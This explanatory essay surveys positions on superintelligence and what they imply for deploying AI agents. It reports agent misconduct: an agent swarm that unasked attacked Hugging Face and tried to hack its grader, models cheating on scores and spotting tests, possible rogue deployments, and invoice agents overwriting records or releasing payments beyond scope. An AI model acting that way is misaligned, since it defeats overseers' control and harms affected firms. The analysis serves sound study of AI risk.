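# Concern about superintelligence and the responsible deployment of AI agents

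## What AI agents and superintelligence are, and where development stands

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on real systems, with limited human direction. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it, and researchers disagree about when, or whether, anyone will. Some fear that people could not control such a system.

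Meanwhile, companies, public services and AI laboratories have to decide what their current agents may do and who is responsible for the results. These decisions are connected to superintelligence because several of the companies that hope to build it also sell agents and use them to help develop their next models. It is much less clear how far concern about superintelligence should change everyday decisions about agents.

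### An agent at work

Suppose a firm wants to reconcile a month's supplier invoices. Each invoice should match a purchase order (what the firm agreed to buy) and a delivery record (what arrived). A clerk types in the goal: match the March invoices against orders and deliveries, and list any mismatches.

The agent consists of a language model, which takes in text and produces text, and a program wrapped around it. The program gives the model its instructions and a list of tools, such as a search of the accounting database. The model first produces a plan to fetch the invoices and orders, compare them, and write up the differences. It then produces a request for the search tool, with the dates filled in. The program runs the search and adds the result, say 412 invoices, to the text the model receives next. The model produces another request, and the cycle repeats until the differences are written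 up, the program reaches a limit on time or money, or a person stops it.

AI agents differ from older office automation mainly in that nobody fixes their steps in advance. Suppose an invoice is for £4,800 but the matching order is for £4,080. A conventional script would flag the mismatch and move on. An agent may search the firm's email, find a message from the supplier raising the price, and mark the difference as explained. It might instead write to the supplier, overwrite the order so the figures agree, or release the payment. Any of these steps could shorten the list of mismatches.

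The agent's authorised scope is the set of systems, data and actions that the firm has permitted it to use for this task. The agent may be technically able to act outside that scope. If the clerk lends it a login that can also change suppliers' bank details, it can change them, but doing so would still be outside its scope. Autonomy is how much the agent does between one human decision and the next. An agent that works all night but can only read records has a lot of autonomy and a narrow scope. If it could instead pay any supplier but needed a person to approve each payment, it would have a wide scope and little autonomy.

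Deployment means putting an AI system to real use. The invoice agent is deployed externally because the firm is a customer of the company that built the model, even though the agent runs on the firm's own computers. Internal deployment is use inside the company that built the model. For example, agents at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, launch and monitor training runs for new models and write code for the systems that serve models to users, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026).

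### Superintelligence and the terms around it

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as a system that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Chess programs have beaten the best human players for years, but they do not qualify because they surpass humans in only one domain.

Human-level general AI, which many people call artificial general intelligence or AGI, would do about as well as a capable person across the whole range of intellectual work. A company could run thousands of copies day and night, so it could still change a great deal, but skilled people could in principle follow and check what any one copy did. A superintelligence would by definition be much more able than the people checking it, and most of the worry about control starts with that gap in ability. Bostrom thought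 the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably be short.

Today's systems are hard to place on this scale. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes their capabilities as "jagged". Leading systems answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science, yet struggle to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. If that pattern lasts, there may never be a day when AI is "human-level", because it could be far better than people at most things and still worse at a few.

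Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. In the invoice case, that is accurate books, not merely an empty list of mismatches. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes, and it can happen without superintelligence. In a "rogue deployment", agents keep working on their own without any human knowing. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents that these companies use internally could plausibly have started a minimal rogue deployment, and they plausibly had a motive to do so.

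Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then speed up further development. OpenAI uses the term more loosely, for any process in which AI speeds up the development of future AI. By that definition, it has arguably begun. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, mostly because of its own AI.

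### What responsible deployment asks for

"Responsible deployment" has no single agreed definition, but in ordinary use it has four requirements, which the invoice agent illustrates. The firm states the agent's purpose, so that somebody can tell when the agent has strayed from it. It limits the risk by working out the worst the agent could do and making sure that the firm and its suppliers can bear it. Even a limit of £500 per payment would allow £206,000 to leave the account over 412 invoices. The firm also names a person who answers for what the agent does. Finally, it makes sure that staff can reverse a wrong entry and that a supplier whose payment went astray can reach someone and get the money.

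These demands suit present harms, meaning those that AI systems already cause or could cause at today's capability, such as errors, fraud, discrimination and security breaches. They are poorly suited to superintelligence, because nobody knows how to work out the worst harm that a system far more capable than its overseers could cause, and no payment could compensate for a permanent loss of control.

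All four demands concern when to rely on an agent. People trust a system when they rely on it without checking every result. A system is trustworthy when it would do what they rely on it to do, including in cases that nobody has tried. People can trust a system more or less than it deserves. The finance manager may stop reading the agent's reports after three months without a problem, even though the agent hasn't changed since the first week and may not have faced a well-forged invoice in that time. Another firm may see one bad demonstration and refuse an agent that makes fewer mistakes than its clerks. Trust-building practices, such as keeping a log of actions that an auditor can inspect, give others checkable reasons to rely on a system or its developer. They aim to match trust to trustworthiness, which will sometimes mean less trust.

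### From Bostrom's book to working agents

Bostrom argued that a sufficiently capable system could be dangerous without malice, because almost any final goal would give it reason to keep itself running, protect its goal from change and gather resources. In his example, a system whose only aim is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, turns the whole Earth into computing hardware for the calculation. Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended the book. Reviewers were more divided; *The Economist* found much of it speculative but still worth serious thought.

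The worry reached a much wider audience on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics, including Human Rights Watch and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, objected that talk of future catastrophe drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, and that some signatories were funding the systems they warned about. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center, replied that societies can manage several risks at once.

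Agents played little part in that dispute because they barely worked. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* still described them as unable to reliably handle even the work of a remote assistant. According to METR, agents mostly had the skills for single steps but failed at stringing many together.

That weakness shrank quickly. The length of software and research tasks that the best systems completed with a 50% success rate rose from about 40 minutes in January 2025 to over two hours in August, according to a study cited in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025). Heavy use followed, especially inside the laboratories. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth.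 Consumer use lags behind. In *AI #196*, the blogger thezvi reports, without giving a source, that shopping through agents grew 80-fold in three months from a tiny base.

### Capability in late 2026

The best-known measure of agents' progress is METR's time horizon. METR has people with suitable expertise carry out a set of tasks, most of them in software, and records how long they take. It then runs AI models on the same tasks. Models do well on tasks that take people minutes and worse on tasks that take them hours, so METR can estimate the length of task at which a given model succeeds half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists these values:

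| Model | Release | METR's time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in just under three years. The 12-hour horizon in the last row refers to self-contained tasks with a clear test of success. It does not mean that the agent runs for 12 hours, or that it can do half of what a programmer does in a long day. METR's uncertainty range for the figure ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR with too few failures to fix an upper limit.

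On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. The original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months. Some capabilities continue to grow exponentially, but work that needs judgement lags behind. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

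The split may arise because developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the result at once, as in coding and mathematics. A choice of research direction can't be checked this way. The gap between models' strongest and weakest abilities is now very large. thezvi also reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, with a proof in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. A model therefore appears to have helped settle the problem Bostrom used as his example, in the same month that METR's staff could not use any of the tests that models had designed.

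In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum post of 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. METR had averaged only the successful human attempts and had used rough estimates where no human succeeded. The doubling time changed by less than 10% across all the variations, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 up or down. An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor moves the whole trend line without changing its slope, whereas one that grew with task length would change the slope. That could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test it.

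Neither the slope nor the level of METR's chart directly measures how well agents do real work. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By October, then, they succeeded half the time on tasks of perhaps two or three hours, while METR's chart had already put a model released in February at 12 hours. OpenAI's agents also did better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks in writing code for serving models.

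In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks favour clearly defined tasks, so forecasts that extrapolate from them overstate both what agents can do now and how fast they will improve. The evidence largely supports him on current ability, although OpenAI's tasks and METR's differ too much for an exact comparison. His claim about speed is weaker. It rests on his finding that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. The 80% threshold is sensible for a firm that wants to leave an agent unsupervised, but success rates that double or nearly triple in seven months hardly suggest that progress is stalling.

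Other recent evidence supports a similar view of current capabilities. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on actual tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None met the institute's standard for an employee, though those two models lead Epoch's own capability index. One user, thezvi, reported the impression in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent but in many ways less useful.

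Agents that fall short as employees can still help people work faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) reports a pilot study in which participants were randomly assigned to use Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The study used a single task with an easily measured result, so it falls on the favourable side of the split that METR's update describes.

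Testing has another weakness that better tasks will not fix. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

A firm could decide what its invoice agent may do without considering superintelligence. It could look only at the agent's error rates, what its mistakes cost and who corrects them. A laboratory could treat the agents that monitor its training runs in the same way. Whether that would be enough depends on whether taking superintelligence seriously changes what one should do with agents now, which cannot be determined from error rates.

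## The main positions on superintelligence and what each implies for AI agents

Views on superintelligence range from calls for a worldwide ban to the charge that the subject is a sales pitch. People disagree about whether anyone could control a superintelligent system, how soon someone might build one, and how much to believe the companies that are trying. They agree more often about how to handle AI agents, though usually for different reasons.

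### Do not build it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, state this position most bluntly in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They start from the fact that developers don't write a model's aims into it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and developers can't tell from those numbers what the model will pursue in a new situation. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced a species that invented contraception. Similarly, a model selected for helpful answers might acquire aims that only coincided with helpfulness during training. Like Bostrom, they expect a superintelligence with such aims to take resources that people need to live, and they think nobody could stop it.

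Yudkowsky and Soares's best argument is that developers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to escape, but the methods have to work on a system that could. Engineers usually learn to make things safe by studying the ones that failed, but if these methods fail on a system that can escape, nobody will get to correct the mistake. The two therefore want governments to halt development by treaty and to monitor large collections of AI chips.

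People can support a ban without accepting all of this. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. The signatories include Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

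Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, offers a version with more direct consequences for agents. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he would bar systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence, and allow systems with two of these properties only with major precautions. He worries least about systems with just one. For example, an auction-bidding bot is autonomous but narrow, a small language model is general but not very able, and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best Go players, excelled at only one game.

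He calls the permitted systems "Tool AI". People make the important decisions, and any autonomous system comes with a guarantee that limits what it can do. A guarantee, in his sense, is a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields. He hopes mathematical proof will eventually supply the reason, for example by showing that a person can always shut the system down. So far such proofs work for fairly short programs and simple properties.

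Aguirre thought tools comparable to the best systems of his day were probably manageable. The best agents of late 2026 are much more capable than those systems. They work autonomously on a wide range of tasks, and Claude appears to have helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, so it is hard to say which of the three properties they still lack.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not reach superintelligence first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. Aguirre answers the first two. A race between the United States and China, he writes, only determines which nation superintelligence takes over first. As for the benefits, humanity can wait until the technology is safe and almost everyone will still enjoy them, though many people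 would miss out. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Aguirre accepts that slower cures are a real loss, but thinks AI tools used by medical researchers would recover much of it.

Amodei's third reason is harder to settle. Today's models mostly behave well, and some people take that as a sign that later ones will too. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed over how much this matters. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that good behaviour from a system that could not win a conflict is weak evidence about one that could. This is a fair point, but it also rules out most of the evidence that could ever count against them. Such evidence could still come from a method that read a model's aims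 from its internal workings and correctly predicted its behaviour in situations nobody had tried, or from capability levelling off well short of superintelligence. Their argument shows that alignment could fail without warning, but it does not establish the claim in their book's title that it must fail.

### Slow down and attach conditions

Amodei shares much of the worry about control but has kept building AI. In September 2026 he called on AI companies, including his own, to improve their models more slowly. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement. The second is that a swarm of agents OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to do this, and it had nothing to do with their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves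 for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program that graded it. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm that is more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting access to its staff and systems, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but companies would have to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and the evaluators would confirm that they had.

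Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 failed because researchers could have done little with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show the behaviour that researchers need to understand, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In November Amodei also outlined legislation with required risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. He also said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

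The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei explains neither why he believes AI can be built safely nor how he would find out if he were wrong. Amodei would presumably reply that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and that outsiders will check their work. Care alone doesn't answer the objection, because it reduces the risk only if someone knows which precautions are needed. Outside checks are a partial answer, since an evaluator who doesn't depend on Anthropic's success is more likely to notice trouble. But Zvi also reports that the AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect.

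Others doubt the need to slow down at all. The newsletter Noahpinion breaks the case for pacing into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be seriously risky, and building the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. The first claim is the least certain, since OpenAI's agents still fail at most of the longer research tasks they try alone. But Amodei's argument depends only on AI development moving faster than safety work, and AI can speed it up that much while people still do much of the research.

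A slowdown in building more powerful models would change little for most businesses. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that if companies stopped building them tomorrow, everyone could keep using the current models and finding new uses for them. A proposal from Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also targets new models. According to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*, he wants developers to share each new model with a US standards body 30 days before launch, with a coordinated slowdown if major risks emerge.

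Paul Christiano thinks the danger of an AI takeover is closer than most people realise. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers and made ChatGPT possible. He led safety work at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he speaks for himself. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which he and Wiblin have since published with an introduction. He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge on Earth, and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military.

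Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes the real figure is much lower, because he does not expect them to take the very fastest route, but he still considers it exceptionally high. He also says that any such number is a subjective opinion, since there is no quantitative model or set of similar events to base it on. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, also reports an estimated one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as putting the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%. The coin flip and the 10% are not directly comparable, because the first assumes maximum haste and has no end date, while the second covers a single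 year and allows for some caution.

Developers train models to get high scores, and the models increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A sufficiently capable model could get the best score by seizing control of whatever does the scoring, and it would then have to stop people from taking back control. In Wiblin's summary, the Hugging Face agents took most of these steps. They took over the computers that ran their evaluation, but they did not treat humans as obstacles or aim at a full takeover.

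The argument is most open to challenge at those missing steps. Zvi, who is sympathetic to Christiano, lists several ways the sequence could end early. The AI might get its reward and lose interest in further control, it might hold back because of the risks, or people might notice in time. Christiano replies to the last of these that companies' risk assessment is probably not good enough to rely on. He therefore wants a pause now, while it is still possible. According to Patel, he thinks laboratories should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If China stole a superintelligence halfway through its development, the laboratories could no longer slow down even if they saw things going wrong.

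Christiano gave a two-thirds chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence will not have arrived by November 2027, so its absence then would be only weak evidence against his forecast. It would be stronger evidence against it if penalties taught models to stop cheating in settings the penalties had never covered, or if the recent doubling in the pace of progress turned out to be temporary.

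### Keep building and learn from use

Mark Zuckerberg, who heads Meta, rejected Amodei's proposal within days. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he thinks each laboratory has the responsibility and the incentive to slow down when safety requires it, without waiting for the others. He argues that customers will avoid agents that ignore their instructions and that companies are liable for harm. Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to do the same. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, goes further and says AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

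The US administration reaches the same conclusion because it fears losing. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump answered Amodei's call with "whoever wins AI wins", and Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* attributes his refusal to fear of China. Christiano's point about theft weakens this argument, because a foreign state that can steal the weights would also get whatever a faster American laboratory builds.

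OpenAI made a thoughtful case for continuing in its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It argued that releasing steadily stronger systems, unlike a sudden release after years of secret work, lets people discover problems while the stakes are small and gives institutions time to adapt. OpenAI added that it would significantly change its plans if the balance shifted because deployment was empowering criminals or speeding up an unsafe race.

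The programmer Jeremy Howard wants more openness than any of them. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Howard argues that recursive self-improvement should be open to as many people as possible, because a laboratory that keeps its best model for its own research gains power over everyone else. He suggests a laboratory that really wanted a slowdown could stop using its top-ranked model for its own frontier research and give everyone else access.

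Zuckerberg's argument works best for faults that customers can see. A retailer will drop an agent that keeps breaking its website, but the retailer can't tell whether the model would behave differently if nobody were watching, or what the model's developer lets it do in-house. The Hugging Face agents were not even on sale, since OpenAI was still testing them. Competition can also reward companies for hiding faults. Homeland Security Newswire cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result.

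A defender of Zuckerberg can point to liability, which also covers harms to people who never bought the product. Amodei also wants to keep liability but considers it insufficient alone. It applies only after harm has occurred and only up to what a company can pay, so it is much better suited to harms like a broken website than to an AI takeover.

The natural test is how developers behave under pressure, and so far the record is mixed. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. The pause was expensive, and no law required it. But safety testers then told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, partly because it recognised about half the tests as tests, and OpenAI released it anyway. If customers and courts keep rewarding releases like that, the incentives Zuckerberg relies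 on are weaker than he thinks.

### AI as normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject the assumption, shared by the positions above, that superintelligence would arrive as a powerful actor that somebody must control, race towards or forbid. They regard superintelligence, as usually conceived, as incoherent.

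Their argument depends on separating stages that people tend to treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations adopt those products and change how they work. Different things limit the speed of each stage, and the last is usually the slowest. Factory owners took decades to benefit much from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy on a similar timescale. Meanwhile, people would still make the important decisions and would spend more and more of their work supervising AI.

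Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the ability to absorb failures and recover from them. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, since its main dangers would then resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. They present their view of AI as the median outcome and give no probabilities. That is honest, but it limits their argument, because a person can agree about the median and still want precautions against the worst tenth of cases.

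The larger difficulty is that AI developers, unlike factory owners, adopt their own systems at once, for work they understand completely, and need nobody's permission. The adoption lag that protects everyone else barely exists for them, as OpenAI's steep monthly rise in agent use suggests. Narayanan (2026) partly concedes this in *What will be left for us to work on?*. He told machine-learning researchers in a July lecture that the framework holds unless a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement makes the future unlike the past. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work.

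Narayanan is probably right about jobs. Hospitals and courts will not reorganise in a month just because a laboratory has a better model. But Christiano's scenario could take place almost entirely on computers that AI companies own, so slow adoption elsewhere would offer little protection. The exception Narayanan allows for is the case that worries Amodei and Christiano, so the three now disagree mainly about how likely it is.

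Informed people disagree less about superintelligence than the tone of the debate implies. According to Patel, Erdil gives about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion (very rapid recursive self-improvement) will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Both think that either probability calls for a serious plan. Users' experience offers some evidence for scepticism. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a reader who works with AI all day says he sees nothing like what Patel describes. Patel agrees that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030.

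Narayanan and Kapoor say they have tried to make predictions that can test whether AI is behaving like normal technology. Large changes across the economy within months would count heavily against their view, as would AI research that kept accelerating at a laboratory after people had stopped doing most of it.

### Superintelligence as a sales pitch

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, think the power of AI is exaggerated. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, they argue that companies use the label "AI" to sell various kinds of automation as something close to a mind. In their view, people who predict paradise and people who predict extinction both help sell these products by telling the public that they are immensely powerful and inevitable. They say the harms fall on workers who lose pay or security, writers and artists whose work companies take for training, and people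 who get a chatbot when they need a nurse or a caseworker.

Bender had made a similar argument in March 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in AI development. She and three co-authors, including Timnit Gebru, replied that people should worry less about imaginary "powerful digital minds" and more about the companies that claim to be building them. They wanted developers to disclose their training data and be accountable for what their systems produce.

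The companies' financial interests give this suspicion some force. Homeland Security Newswire reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. A warning that a product may be too powerful to control is also a claim about how good the product is. Alberto reports that some readers saw Amodei's essay as a marketing ploy ahead of the listing. Chinese state media also saw the essay as self-interested, but as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

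But a motive for making a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. Hinton and Bengio give similar warnings without running an AI company, and Aguirre wants to forbid the product that the warning supposedly advertises. The Hugging Face attack also happened, whatever anyone stood to gain from talking about it. Bender and Hanna's readers can reasonably reply that an attack by badly contained software is a failure by the company that ran it, and that describing the agents as a devoted collective shifts attention from the company to the software. Alberto says the incidents may reflect uncontrollable technology or plain negligence, and that the difference doesn't matter for his purposes, but it matters a good deal for deciding who should pay.

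Whether talk of superintelligence draws attention away from present harms is a separate question, which researchers have tested in experiments. The claim about motives could also be tested. If AI companies lobbied for binding rules that cost them revenue, and kept doing so after their share listings, that would be hard to explain with the sales-pitch theory. Amodei's outline for legislation is a start, though so far it has required little of him beyond what Anthropic was already offering.

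Some people share Bender and Hanna's distrust of the companies but take the technology more seriously. Stephen Casper, an academic who works on AI governance, told Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk, that he worries relatively little about a rogue superintelligence causing extinction. He is much more worried that a handful of companies will wield extremely powerful AI and leave the public enfeebled. Shapira does fear extinction, but the two agreed that slowing AI development would make the world safer. Casper even said he would prefer less alignment research.

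### Should a coding agent change live systems without approval?

Suppose an online retailer uses an agent to fix bugs in its website's software. An engineer now reviews each change before it reaches customers. The engineer is slow and approves nearly everything, so a manager proposes letting the agent release its own changes.

The table's middle column gives the closest statement from someone who holds each position. The right-hand column gives an inference from that position, which the people named might not accept.

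| Position | What a holder has said | What it implies for the retailer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do not build it | In *Engineering the future*, Aguirre says that people should not delegate key decisions, and that autonomous systems need guarantees that limit their actions. | No, unless someone can state the chance of a harmful change and justify the number. |
| Slow down and attach conditions | Amodei wants developers to take adequate time to align and safeguard models, with outside evaluators to confirm it. | Perhaps, for limited changes and with a model that outsiders have examined. |
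| Keep building and learn from use | Kitson quotes Zuckerberg: "People won’t want to use agents that are misaligned with them". | The retailer decides, because it bears the losses. It should start small and learn. |
| AI as normal technology | Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, expect people to keep control and to spend more of their work on supervising AI. | Not at first. Later, yes for routine changes that staff can easily reverse. |
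| Superintelligence as a sales pitch | Bender and Hanna urge people to ask what a system automates, who benefits and who gets hurt. | No, unless a named person remains answerable and the engineers have a say. |

The Zuckerberg quotation comes from Kitson (2026), in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*.

All five positions give the retailer a reason to keep the engineer during the agent's first week. Aguirre would object to handing over the decision, Amodei would cite agents that attacked systems they hadn't been told to target, and Zuckerberg would point to the lawsuit. Narayanan and Kapoor would treat the agent like any other new and unproven machinery. Bender and Hanna would ask who is accountable to a customer whose order disappeared. The retailer can therefore act without first deciding which position on superintelligence is right.

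The agreement weakens as experience builds up. After a year without a serious fault, Zuckerberg's argument, and Narayanan and Kapoor's, would favour dropping the approvals for routine work, since the agent has been reliable and the engineer's time is better spent elsewhere. Bender and Hanna's objection would be just as strong, because a low error rate does not make anyone answerable for the errors. Aguirre would still want a numerical limit on the risk. If the agent makes 200 changes a day and the retailer can tolerate one serious failure a year, the chance of failure per change must be below about 1 in 73,000, and the retailer needs a reason to expect next year's changes to resemble last year's.

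Similar alliances appear over policy. Zuckerberg and Amodei both want outside evaluators inside AI companies, Zuckerberg because he considers it good business practice already and Amodei because it could let others verify a slowdown. Both also want to restrain recursive self-improvement. Mathur reports that Meta has committed most of its computing power to products that serve people rather than to a race for self-improving AI, while Amodei wants speed limits in law. The difference between a voluntary commitment and a law would matter once a rival pulled ahead, because Meta can revise its own commitment at any time.

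Amodei and Christiano put the most weight on who owns the live system. If a retailer's agent goes wrong, the website fails and the retailer loses sales. If the same agent works at an AI developer, the live system may be one that trains the next model or monitors other agents, and an unreviewed change could weaken the controls that everyone else relies on. On their view, the developer should keep its engineer long after the retailer has let its own move on to other work. Narayanan and Kapoor's framework gives less reason to treat the two companies differently, unless recursive self-improvement is the exception that Narayanan allows for.

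## How the same properties of agents cause failures now and could cause loss of control

An agent that edits a retailer's website and one that edits an AI developer's training code may run on the same model and can fail in the same way. Someone gives the agent a goal that leaves things out. The agent searches for a plan that scores well on the goal as written, and the plan requires some extra access. The agent is able to act on it, and people notice late. At the retailer, this ends in lost orders. People who fear loss of control think the same sequence, with a far more capable system, could end with nobody able to step in.

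### From an incomplete goal to a late correction

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, described most of this sequence when agents barely worked. They wrote for researchers on algorithmic fairness and accountability, who mostly study present harms. They treat agency as a matter of degree and name four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination:

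- Underspecification is how far a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- Goal-directedness is how far it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is how far its decisions depend on one another over a long period.
- Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.

A search engine scores low on all four properties, because the user types the queries, picks the papers and writes the literature review. A system that writes the review itself when given a topic scores higher. A factory robot can run for months without an operator and still have little agency, because it affects only the product in front of it.

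Agents are useful partly because people can leave steps unspecified, since spelling out every step would take longer than doing the work. But people have wishes about the steps they leave open, and they rarely write them all down. A clerk who asks an agent to match invoices to orders doesn't add "and don't change the orders", because a colleague wouldn't need to be told. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier uses the term "genie behavior" for what can result, which is that the agent follows the request exactly as worded, like a genie in a story, and violates the unstated wishes.

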